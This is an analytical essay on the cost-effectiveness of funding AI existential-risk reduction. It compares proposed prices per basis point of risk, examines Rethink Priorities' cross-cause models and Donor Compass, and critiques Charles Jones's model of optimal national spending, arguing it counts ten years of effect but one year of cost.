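A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) objected that the $10 million figure is hard to reconcile with how cheaply GiveWell's charities save lives. The objection is correct for a donor who can give to anything, because being willing to pay $10 million to save a life is no reason to do so when the same money could save 2,000. The objection is weaker for a government agency that could not spend its budget on malaria nets abroad, because its real alternatives may cost millions of dollars per life saved.

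People often express such comparisons as a price per basis point of risk removed. The proposed prices differ by a factor of more than 60,000, mostly because the people proposing them were answering different questions.

| Price per basis point | Basis | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | All the money for reducing existential risk, divided by all the risk | What price should a funder of this work always accept? |
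| $100 million to $1 billion | One grantmaker's sense of the grants available | What will the next basis point cost? |
| $3 billion | The largest effort humanity could plausibly make | When is a project too inefficient to consider? |
| $4 billion | 800,000 present lives at $5,000 each | When do malaria nets become the better choice? |
| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy's value of $200 trillion for saving the world | When does established global development work become the better choice? |
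| $340 billion | 34,000 American lives at $10 million each | What is the reduction worth to the United States? |

The lowest price comes from Sempere, who assumed that funders had $3 billion to $15 billion for reducing existential risk and that the total risk was 7% to 30%. Spending all of that money to bring the risk to zero would cost about $5.4 million per basis point on average. A funder should accept any offer at that price, because if every basis point cost less, the community could remove the whole risk and still have money left. The figure was based partly on Open Philanthropy having around $10 billion, and it rises with the money available, so a community with twice as much to spend should always accept about $10.8 million per basis point.

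Sempere based the $3 billion maximum on an imagined, enormous version of the Manhattan Project. It would employ 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. A project that costs more per basis point uses a method that could not solve the problem even with most of humanity's effort behind it. Sempere concedes that the maximum doesn't strictly limit what a small donor should pay, since the donor may care more about the future than humanity as a whole does. Its range, from $400 million to $23 billion, is also too wide to settle close cases.

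The grantmaker's range of $100 million to $1 billion is a gut feeling about what the available grants achieve. Dividing it by 800,000 expected deaths gives $125 to $1,250 per present life, the same range that the forecaster Eli Lifland calculated from commonly assumed effects of risk reduction. Both may have used the same assumptions, so the match is weak evidence that either is right.

Open Philanthropy's $20 billion is equivalent to $25,000 per present life, five times the malaria benchmark. Sempere notes that the $20 billion, like the $4 billion, is an upper limit for choosing between causes.

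The $340 billion figure counts only Americans, although the same reduction in risk would also protect everyone else. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, which uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament, recommends valuing the reduction separately for each country, because governments have different resources and place different values on a life. The value of a one-basis-point reduction therefore depends on which government is paying for it, even if everyone agrees about the risk from AI.

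In the running example, the programme costs $200 million per basis point, one-twentieth of the $4 billion at which a donor should switch to malaria nets. But a grantmaker choosing between AI safety projects should reject it if another project has the field's average effect in Sempere's simulation and so costs $7.4 million per basis point, because the programme would then cost 27 times as much for the same effect.

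### Counting the next few generations

The $4 billion price is based only on people alive today. In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy also counted everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, but nobody after that. Duffy calls this the common-sense case for reducing existential risk, because it does not depend on a time of perils or on people settling space.

Duffy considered 12 hypothetical projects that cost $100 million each. They differ in how likely they are to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be good, how much harm they do if the effect is bad, and how much risk they remove if they succeed. The table lists six of them, along with malaria nets and campaigns to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

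| Use of the money | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected basis points removed per $1 billion | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 |
| Project 2 | 20% | 55% | 0.3 | 47 |
| Project 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| Project 5 | 90% | 55% | 1.5 | 200 |
| Project 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Project 10 | 90% | 90% | 72 | 8,525 |
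| Malaria nets | – | – | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher value for hens | – | – | – | 1,132 |
| Cage-free campaigns, lower value for hens | – | – | – | 73 |

Malaria nets come between projects 1 and 2. A project therefore has to remove between 0.2 and 0.3 basis points per $1 billion to match them, or one basis point per $3.3 billion to $5 billion. This is close to the $4 billion for present lives alone, even though Duffy counts more people. One reason is that nets are cheaper in Duffy's model, at about $52 per healthy year instead of the $100 in the running example.

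Duffy treats two causes as competitive unless one is at least ten times as cost-effective as the other, because all the estimates are rough. A project has to remove about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to beat malaria nets by that margin. The programme in the running example removes 5, which makes it 22 to 44 times as cost-effective as the nets in Duffy's model.

The comparison with cage-free campaigns depends on how much a hen's suffering counts. The higher figure in the table uses estimates based on Rethink Priorities' research, in which the range of a hen's possible welfare, if hens are sentient, is on average 29% of a human's. On these estimates, a project would have to remove roughly 10 basis points per $1 billion to match the campaigns, twice what the programme in the running example removes. If the figure for hens is only 1% to 4%, less than 1 basis point is enough, and the AI programme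 is clearly the better choice. The benchmark therefore contains an unverifiable parameter, as the estimate for AI does, and plausible values for hens would lead a donor to opposite choices.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are plausible. Duffy considers project 10, with an expected 72 basis points per $1 billion, implausible. Sempere's average for the AI safety community is 136, almost twice that. A grantmaker who required new projects to match Sempere's average would reject every project that Duffy considers plausible.

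Donors who are averse to making no difference or doing harm also need to know more than the expected number of basis points. Projects 4 and 5 have almost the same expected effect, but if project 5 has any effect, there is a 45% chance that it raises the risk. Duffy tested two formulas that give extra weight to bad outcomes, and under both, project 5 is worse than doing nothing even at low levels of aversion. Project 4 remains worth funding, but it is a tenth as good as malaria nets under one formula and twice as good under the other.

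Duffy lists several assumptions that favour the existential risk projects, including that each project is beneficial in expectation and that any harm is limited to roughly the size of the possible benefit. A donor can therefore use the study to estimate how much a helpful project has to achieve, but not to determine whether a particular project is helpful.

### What it would be worth to find out

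HM Treasury recommends research and pilot studies when an appraisal lacks evidence. The value of information is how much better a funder expects its decision to turn out if it learns something first. The funder can estimate this value for a piece of research by asking how often the results would change the decision.

Suppose p is 5%, and the AI programme has a 10% chance of removing 0.1% of the risk and otherwise does nothing. It would then save an expected 40,000 lives, more than the 20,000 that malaria nets would save, so a donor who has to decide now should fund it.

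If the donor could learn f first, they would fund the programme only if it works. There is a 10% chance of saving an expected 400,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving 20,000 with nets instead:

0.1 × 400,000 + 0.9 × 20,000 = 58,000

Learning the value of f is therefore worth 18,000 lives, or $90 million at the benchmark of $5,000 per life. It would be reasonable to pay up to that amount, which is most of the programme's cost, for a definite answer.

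No study could give a definite answer, since f is unverifiable. Suppose instead that a study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the programme works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A favourable result raises the probability that the programme works from 10% to 31%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 2.7%. The donor should switch to nets if this probability falls below 5%, so an unfavourable result would change the decision. The study is worth 6,800 lives, or $34 million.

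A weaker study might be worth nothing. If the chance of a favourable result is 60% when the programme works and 40% when it doesn't, an unfavourable result lowers the probability that the programme works only to 6.9%. The donor should fund the programme whatever the study finds, so the study isn't worth paying for if it would inform no other decision.

These calculations depend on the initial probability of 10%, which is also a judgement. Learning f for certain would be worth $19 million if that probability were 1%, $95 million if it were 5% and $50 million if it were 50%. The information is most valuable at 5% because the donor is then indifferent between the two options. Someone who is confident that the programme works, or that it doesn't, has less to gain from finding out.

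With f fixed at 0.1%, learning whether p is 0.38% or 5% has no value to this donor because it would not change the choice. The programme saves an expected 30,400 lives at the lower figure and 400,000 at the higher one, and both are more than 20,000.

Learning p is useful if p might be below the threshold. If 0.12% and 5% are equally likely, a donor who learns that p is 0.12% would switch to nets and save 10,400 more lives. Since there is a 50% chance of this, the information is worth 5,200 lives on average, or $26 million.

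Learning the value of p also becomes useful if f is less certain. If the programme has only a 10% chance of working, it saves an expected 3,040 lives when p is 0.38% and 40,000 when p is 5%. If these two values are equally likely, learning which is right is worth about 8,500 lives, or $42 million. A donor who varied p but kept f fixed at 0.1% would have concluded that this information was worthless.

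For some decisions, p may not matter. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. A regulator who wants more safety research must decide where to take the extra computing power from. Taking it from capability research delays more advanced systems, so the decision depends on how much customers would gain from those systems. If that gain is above a threshold, all the extra computing power should come from customers. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

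In Gan's model, this threshold is the same whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% or 75%. Learning which figure is right would therefore not help the regulator make this choice. The threshold does change with the cost of delay and the value customers place on AI services, so research into those would be more useful.

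## Simulating all the uncertain inputs together

Switching values test one input at a time, but often several inputs are wrong at once. Suppose a donor choosing between the $100 million AI programme and malaria nets thinks p is between 0.5% and 50%, and f is between 0.01% and 1%. The programme saves twice as many expected lives as the nets if p is at its lowest and f is 0.1%, or if f is at its lowest and p is 5%. A donor who tested one input at a time would therefore call the decision robust. But if both are at their lowest, the programme saves only 4,000 expected lives, a fifth as many as the nets.

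The more inputs an estimate has, the more such combinations there are. Ten inputs with a low and a high value each have 1,024 combinations in which every input is extreme. Starting from the best guesses and moving one input at a time to its low and high values covers 21 cases, including the starting one, but none of those 1,024. Checking only the worst combination doesn't solve the problem, because that combination may be very unlikely.

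### Drawing every input at random

A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for how likely each combination of input values is. The donor chooses a probability distribution for each input. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times.

For the running example, suppose the donor thinks p is equally likely to fall within any doubling between 0.5% and 50%, so that 1% to 2% is as likely as 10% to 20%, and treats f the same way between 0.01% and 1%. If a computer draws both numbers 100,000 times and multiplies each pair by 8 billion lives, the nets save more lives in about 6,100 draws, or 6%. The median result is still 400,000 lives, but the average is 1.85 million, which is 92 times what the nets would save. The average is so much higher because a draw of ten times the median raises it far more than a draw of a tenth of the median lowers it.

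A donor who goes by expected value should still fund the programme, because the average already includes the 6% of cases in which the nets are better. Those cases matter when the donor considers paying for research. Learning p alone would never change the decision, because even if p turned out to be 0.5%, the programme would save over four times as many lives as the nets, averaged over the possible values of f. Learning f alone would not change it either, so each piece of information is worth nothing by itself. Learning both would lead the donor to switch to the nets 6% of the time and would save about 460 more lives on average, worth $2.3 million at $5,000 per life.

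### Which input causes the spread

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the spread of the results among the inputs. It measures spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The share that p causes on its own is

Var(average lives saved at each value of p) / Var(lives saved)

To calculate the top line, one fixes p, averages the result over all values of f, and repeats this for other values of p. If these averages differ a lot, p causes much of the spread in the result.

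In the running example, p and f each cause 30% of the variance. The other 40% comes from their combination, since a high f saves many more lives when p is also high. A test that moves one input at a time can't detect this part. (If the analyst uses the logarithm of lives saved instead, p and f cause half of the variance each and the combined part disappears, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. The result then describes orders of magnitude, whereas a comparison of expected lives depends on the lives themselves.)

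An input can account for much of the variance without being important to the decision. Most of the variance here comes from draws in which the programme saves millions of people and easily beats the nets, but the choice depends on the draws at the low end. Each of the two inputs accounts for 30% of the variance by itself, but learning only one of them has no value to the donor.

### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

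In 2023, Rethink Priorities released the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, an online Monte Carlo tool for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users choose a distribution for each input, and the tool makes 150,000 draws and reports the results in years of healthy human life per $1,000.

In each draw, the tool also picks at random whether a project works and whether humanity suffers a catastrophe. A project that works makes no difference if humanity would have survived anyway.

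The part on existential risk divides the future into eras, each with a fixed yearly chance of extinction that the user can set. For example, a yearly risk of 0.1% for a hundred years and 0.01% for the next nine hundred would give humanity an 83% chance of lasting a thousand years. A project raises or lowers the risk for only a few decades. By default, the model stops counting in 3023, and until then the Earth's capacity limits the population. Users can extend the horizon, in which case people eventually settle other stars and spread in every direction at a constant speed.

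The defaults for AI include a small project and a megaproject that costs at least $8 billion. The megaproject has roughly a 97% chance of having no effect on the risk. If it has an effect, the chance that the effect is good is 70%, so it has about a 2% chance of lowering the risk and a 1% chance of raising it. In one run with the default settings, the megaproject changed the outcome in fewer than 0.4% of the draws, but it still averaged 154 healthy years per $1,000, compared with 21 for a grant that just meets GiveWell's standard.

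A commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement calculated that the megaproject would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6 percentage points for $8 billion to $20 billion. That is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, close to the $200 million in the running example. Malaria nets become the better choice at $4 billion per basis point, so the project would be 12 to 30 times as cost-effective as the nets. But the calculation left out the chance of harm. If 30% of the effects are harmful and as large as the good ones, the reduction shrinks to 0.24 points, the cost rises to between $333 million and $833 million per basis point, and the project would be only 5 to 12 times as cost-effective as the nets.

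### Why the average would not settle

When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the average value of existential risk projects switched between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 draws to the next, and took billions of draws to settle.

One reason is that so few draws matter. A commenter guessed that a project might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. On that guess, a run of 150,000 draws would contain, on average, one or two in which the project averts extinction, and about 22% of runs would contain none.

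The draws that do matter also differ enormously in size. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of both speed and time. If people spread ten times as fast and last ten times as long, the total years they live grow about ten-million-fold. One such draw can outweigh all the others in a run, and if the project backfires in that draw, the run's average is negative. A member of the team explained that if projects backfire in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of runs might have a negative average.

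Extra draws reduce this noise slowly, because the typical error falls with the square root of the number of draws. Making the error 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many draws, or 1.5 billion instead of 150,000.

The swings come from the calculation method and are not evidence that AI safety work does harm. The commenter suggested avoiding most of them by calculating the project's effect on the risk separately and using all the draws to estimate the value of survival. The team was already working on more direct methods.

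Even an exact calculation would depend on its inputs. The time until extinction and the speed of settling other stars had the most influence on the value of existential risk work, while the value of an individual life made little difference. Nobody knows how feasible it is to settle other stars. But according to Rethink Priorities, including almost any chance of fast settlement, however small, makes existential risk work look extremely cost-effective.

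The team was surprised that rare combinations of extreme values also accounted for much of the expected value of more ordinary projects. Some results were too rare and extreme to fit on the model's charts, yet they made up a large part of the average.

### Guessed bounds and missing correlations

If extreme values account for most of the average, the average depends on where someone chose to cut them off. One commenter on the model assumed that the future could contain anywhere from 10²³ to 10⁵⁴ lives, with every order of magnitude equally likely, which gives an average of 1.4 × 10⁵² lives. Reducing the upper bound to 10⁵⁰ divides that average by about 8,700, while reducing the lower bound to 10¹³ cuts it by only about a quarter.

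The shape of the distribution can matter even more than its bounds. The same commenter pointed out that very large futures might be much less likely than moderately large ones. If the range stays the same but each tenfold increase in size is a tenth as likely as the one before, the average drops to about 7 × 10²⁴ lives, smaller by a factor of 2 × 10²⁷. It is hard to imagine how anyone could determine from observation which shape is right.

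Rethink Priorities acknowledges that replacing ignorance with a somewhat arbitrary distribution can create false confidence. This problem also arises in estimates that leave out the distant future. The table shows how the running example changes when the donor uses a different range for f or assumes that p and f are related.

| Assumption | Average margin over malaria nets | Draws in which the nets win |
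|---|---|---|
| f between 0.01% and 1%, unrelated to p | 92 to 1 | 6% |
| f can be as low as 0.001% | 62 to 1 | 24% |
| f can be as high as 10% | 620 to 1 | 4% |
| The higher p is, the lower f is | 20 to 1 | 0% |
| The higher p is, the higher f is | 220 to 1 | 17% |

Moving the upper bound of f changes the average a lot, while moving the lower bound mainly affects how often the nets do better. The last two rows assume a perfect relationship between p and f, and one can argue for a link in either direction. The link is negative if advanced AI is close to impossible to make safe, because p is then high and f is low. It is positive if AI never becomes very powerful, because p is then low and research on controlling very powerful AI achieves little. The programme has the higher average in every row, so a donor who goes by expected value and is sure that the programme can't do harm should fund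 it under all five assumptions.

If a project can do harm, correlations between inputs can reverse the decision to fund it. The 2023 model draws almost every input independently, so it leaves out most of these correlations. Rethink Priorities warned that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would settle space quickly, the expected value of existential risk work could be massively negative.

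A small example shows how. Suppose there is an even chance that the future will be modest, with a value of 1, or vast, with a value of 1,000. A project has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm. If these chances are the same in both futures, its expected effect is 0.4 × 500.5, or about 200 units. Now suppose it has a 95% chance of helping if the future is modest and a 45% chance if the future is vast. The overall chance of helping is still 70%, but the expected effect is

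0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 ≈ −50

A donor who checked each input separately would find nothing wrong, because the correlation leaves every average unchanged. Rethink Priorities did not claim that such a correlation exists, and thought that treating the inputs as independent might be the best option until somebody proposes a specific correlation. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but a poor basis for confidence in the sign of the result, because a fairly modest correlation was enough to change it here.

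Simulations can also make a comparison look less certain than it is. One commenter understood the tool to draw new values for each project, even for inputs that the projects share. Suppose two AI safety projects are equally expensive and act on the same risk, but one removes twice as much of it as the other. p cancels out of the comparison, so the first project is better whatever p is. But if the simulation draws p separately for each project, from 0.5% to 50%, the worse project looks better in 36% of the draws. The grantmaker should draw p once and use it for both.

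### Whether the defaults are too pessimistic

Several readers thought the default settings undervalued AI safety. By default, the small AI project lowers existential risk by 0.01 to 0.55 basis points if it succeeds. This was much too little for one commenter, who also expected that $8 billion could buy more than a 3% chance of success.

A member of the team replied that money alone may not solve the problem. If the technical difficulties are too great, no amount of money will be enough, and if they are small, others will solve them without the project. Even if the project's money produces a solution, companies and governments still have to adopt it. These reasons support a low chance of success, but not any particular figure. Another reader noticed that the megaproject was more likely to fail than the small one, which is hard to explain if money helps at all. A developer agreed and expected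 to revise the settings.

The team also conceded that a few billion dollars might be more likely to have some effect than the default implied, but that any effect might be less likely to be good. Those changes could roughly cancel. For example, if the chance of any effect rises from 3% to 10%, the chance that the effect is good falls from 70% to 55%, and harms are as large as benefits, the expected reduction in risk falls slightly.

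The dispute about the future involved much larger numbers. One critic thought the model undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰, because surviving the present danger might lead to the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives. The team agreed that the model underestimates the expected value of the future, but pointed out that users can enter values for settlement at near light speed and a quintillion minds per star. The model can't represent a population that grows faster than the cube of time. Another reader objected that a thousand years was several times too long for a case that should not depend on the distant future. The developers had disagreed about the figure and chosen it as a compromise.

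The assumed time horizon can determine which cause ranks first. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) compares two assumptions about how long the benefits of preventing a catastrophe last. If they last 10,000 to 100,000 years, the existential risk projects are between five and about a hundred times as cost-effective as the best alternatives. If they last 100 to 1,000 years, the projects are only about as cost-effective as campaigns for cage-free hens. A donor choosing between AI safety and animal welfare could therefore reverse the decision by changing an assumption that can't be verified.

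The team's main reply to its critics was that nobody should rely on the defaults. It had planned to supply well-supported figures but could not agree on them. One reader answered that many users would adopt the defaults anyway, and the team accepted the criticism as fair. Because the defaults are not well supported, they are also weak evidence about AI safety. The model does establish how the result responds to the inputs, whichever side is right about their values.

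### The 2026 successor

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a new model to help divide donations among other charitable funds, and Donor Compass, a tool that lets donors run the model on their own assumptions. The model scores each fund by its effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. Users set how much each period counts.

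Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives the scores for a donor with $10 million who cares only about humans and counts effects beyond 500 years at a tenth of their full value. The sceptical score gives less weight to the top 2.5% of simulated outcomes and none to the most extreme.

| Fund | Expected value | Sceptical of extreme benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
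| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund's expected value is about 5 × 10²⁵ times GiveWell's, although the donor should choose biosecurity over both. If the donor distrusts the best outcomes, GiveWell comes out ahead. The AI fund's sceptical score is negative and about 25 times the size of its expected value, so the expected value must be a small difference between huge gains and huge losses. The published formula implies that its expected value would turn negative if the top 2.5% of outcomes were about 4% smaller, and no one can estimate the size of the best possible futures that precisely.

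Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the 2.5% threshold as a judgement call and says a different threshold would have produced different results. Small changes in how the model divides total extinction risk among AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons can also shift a significant part of the money.

The exact weight on the distant future hardly matters, as long as it is not zero. For the donor in the table, any weight above about 2 in 10²⁷ would make the AI fund beat GiveWell on expected value. In the comments on the launch, a researcher confirmed that the results can be sensitive to any non-zero weight. The fund's own allocation combines 14 sets of assumptions, and five of them, with 30% of the total weight, ignore everything more than a hundred years away. The same researcher said one weakness of the model is that it assumes the time of perils, when extinction risk might stay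 constant or rise and fall repeatedly.

In the new model, the team reduces the estimated effectiveness of everything except AI safety by 40% to allow for the chance that advances in AI will make other charities' work pointless. It reached this figure by informally asking several people. According to Rethink Priorities, raising the reduction to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety, partly because only donors with a certain attitude to risk would back such a long shot. But this test holds attitudes to risk fixed, and the size of the reduction could matter a great deal if they changed too. As of 2026, the team was still working on a fuller sensitivity analysis.

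## How much of national income to spend

A government that wants to reduce the risk from AI has to decide how much its citizens should give up for it. Charles Jones studies this decision for the United States in the paper that the $10 million value of a life came from. Americans would otherwise spend the money on their own consumption, so the price of malaria nets doesn't affect the decision.

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, the total income of the economy, as people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. This suggests that people will give up a lot to avoid a small risk of death, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. At the official value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of GDP for a year. Spread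 over 10 to 20 years, that would be 5% to 10% of income a year, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

### The choice and the risk function

In the model, a typical person has an income of y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. After a period of T years, ten in the baseline, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The person chooses x to maximise

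u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction that consumption brings, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, and V is the value of the rest of the person's life (elsewhere, V is the value at stake for humanity). β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until the satisfaction lost by giving up another dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones assumes that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, so each further dollar given up reduces satisfaction more than the one before.

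The risk function describes what the spending achieves. Jones writes it as an exponential, which is equivalent to

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

where n is the total amount spent, measured in years of GDP. The baseline inputs are:

- The risk without any spending, δ₀, is 1%.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk, so φ is 0.5.
- Spending one full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, so ξ is 0.5.
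- The rest of a 40-year-old's life is worth 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

With these inputs, spending one year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending brings it below 0.5%.

Jones then adjusts the value of life for the delay. In ten years, someone who is 40 now will have about 30 of their remaining 40 years left, so the value falls from 180 to 135. Discounting by 1% a year lowers it to about 122. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

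Jones offers no evidence for either of the two 50% figures and instead varies them widely. Together they imply that each dollar reduces risk very little. Spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which comes to about $1.2 trillion per basis point. The programme in the running example costs $200 million per basis point, about 6,000 times less.

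### What the model recommends

The model implies spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
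| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Catastrophe comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Catastrophe comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

If the money is more effective, the best amount to spend is lower, because early spending has already removed most of the risk that can be removed. The best amount is also lower if the catastrophe is 20 years away instead of 10, because there are more years in which to spend.

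Every row is above 5%, which makes heavy spending look robust. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew all the main inputs at random, with every value in each range equally likely. The ranges were 0% to 2% for the risk, 0% to 100% for the removable share, 0% to 99% for the effect of spending a year's GDP, $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life, and 5 to 20 years for the period. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

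That third of the simulations has no counterpart in the table, because one input alone has to move a long way before the answer is zero. In Jones's model, some spending is worthwhile only if

T × −ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × 122 > 1

At the baseline, the left side is 10 × 0.693 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 4.2. The answer therefore drops to zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, which is the switching value. (A simpler approximation in the paper gives 3 instead of 4.2, and so a switching value of 0.33%.)

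Two inputs can together reduce optimal spending to zero even if neither is extreme. If money can remove only 20% of the risk and a year's GDP removes only 20% of that, the left side is 0.54 and the best amount is zero, although either change alone leaves optimal spending above 5% of GDP. The table contains one pessimistic value each for the risk, the removable share, the effect of a year's GDP and the value of a life. Five of the six possible pairs of these values give an answer of zero. The remaining pair, a 0.5% risk and a life valued at $5 million, gives about 0.6% of GDP.

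The model also assumes that spending never increases the risk. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* worried that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, given how many people in the field accuse one another of making things worse. The running example earlier used a 70% chance that the money helps and a 30% chance that it does equal harm. With those odds, the share of the risk that spending can be expected to remove falls from 50% to 20%, and the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% to 5.9% of national income. If the chance that the money helps is below about 62%, the best amount is zero.

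### How the choice of range affects the result

The simulations draw the risk uniformly from 0% to 2%. Only 12% of that range lies below the switching value of 0.24%, so the choice of distribution makes a risk that low unlikely. Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude might instead treat every doubling between 0.01% and 2% as equally likely, which would put about 60% of the probability below 0.24%.

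The 60% comes from simulations that each find the best amount for someone who knows the inputs, so it doesn't mean that the government should spend nothing. A government that doesn't know the risk should go by its average estimate, as the donor does. That average is 1% under the first distribution, for which the best amount is 15.8% of GDP, and 0.38% under the second, for which it is 5.2%. In the model, switching from the first distribution to the second therefore cuts the recommended spending by two thirds.

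### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The recommended amount has a more serious problem than any of these inputs. Spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, and with the rest of a life worth 122 years of consumption, this is worth

0.0033 × 122 ≈ 0.4 years

The programme would therefore cost almost four times as much as it is worth.

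The discrepancy comes from the units. In the risk function, Jones measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period, so one year's GDP is a tenth of a unit. But when the model compares the cost with the value of life, which is measured in single years of consumption, it treats the same unit as one year's consumption. The model therefore includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

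Jones calculates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, so nobody should pay 158% of a year's GDP to eliminate two thirds of it. The rough calculation about the $100,000 per person avoids this conflict because Jones divides the total by the number of years.

The 15.8% may be meant as a single payment, but the result doesn't hold under that reading either. Jones describes the spending as a "one-time investment" in slides from August 2025, and the economist Danial Lashkari, in the slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, took the baseline to be 0.16 times one year's income of $86,000, or about $14,000 per person. A single payment of that size would reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, which is worth 0.06 years of consumption, less than the 0.16 years it would cost.

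Jones's January 2025 version already has the problem. The August slides use the same inputs and report the same results as the March paper. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) likewise reports an average of just over 8% of GDP, with zero in about a third of the simulations.

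The corrected figures below are recalculated from the equations in the March 2025 paper, and Jones does not report them. Counting all ten years of cost lowers the left side of the condition for spending from 4.2 to 0.42, so the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero.

| Input | Baseline | Switching value in the paper's model | Switching value with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over ten years | 1% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
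| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 12% | None |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 15% | 81% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $2.4 million | $24 million |

The switching value for the risk is 2.3% if one also discounts costs in later years. The second row has no switching value because spending would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk.

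The correction also reverses most of the one-at-a-time results. Spending is still clearly worthwhile in only one of the 11 variations, the one that counts a future generation, at about 5% of GDP a year. The variation in which spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk is close to break-even. The share of simulations in which it is best to spend nothing rises from 33% to about 85%. In Jones's additional simulations, with a risk of up to 10%, that share rises from 13% to about half.

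Averaging the other inputs over Jones's ranges, instead of fixing them at the baseline, slightly lowers the switching value for the risk, to about 2%. That is still twice the average risk in the main set of simulations.

### Who should still favour heavy spending

Jones's 1% risk covers roughly the next decade, while most forecasts run to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, is about 0.05% per decade. The table shows the model's results for this and other figures, with the remaining inputs at the baseline.

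| Risk over the next ten years | Best spending in the paper's model | Best spending with ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters in 2022, spread evenly) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.38% (AI experts in 2022, spread evenly) | 5.4% | 0% |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2.6% (concerned participants in 2023, spread evenly) | 25.9% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

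Before the correction, the superforecasters and the AI experts would have disagreed about whether to spend anything, but after it both should favour spending nothing. Even people who put the risk at 20% by 2100 should favour spending only about 1% of GDP if they spread that risk evenly over the period. Someone who expects half of the 20% to fall within the next ten years should favour 15.8%. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% had no deadline, so it supports spending 8.3% of GDP only if all of that risk falls within the next ten years.

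These results still depend on Jones's assumption that a year's GDP achieves so little, but one can test a particular budget without it. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs a tenth of a year's income, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 / 122, or about 0.08 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the spending must cut it by 8%, but Jones's risk function predicts a cut of just over 3%. The spending would therefore be worthwhile if it were two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes. If the risk is 0.05% per decade, as the superforecasters estimate, even eliminating it would not justify the cost.

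In the August slides, Jones suggests a more modest amount, calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. To be worthwhile, this spending would have to reduce the risk by about 0.03 percentage points over the decade. Jones's risk function again gives less than half the required reduction, but the requirement is small enough that a modest disagreement about effectiveness would change whether the spending is justified.

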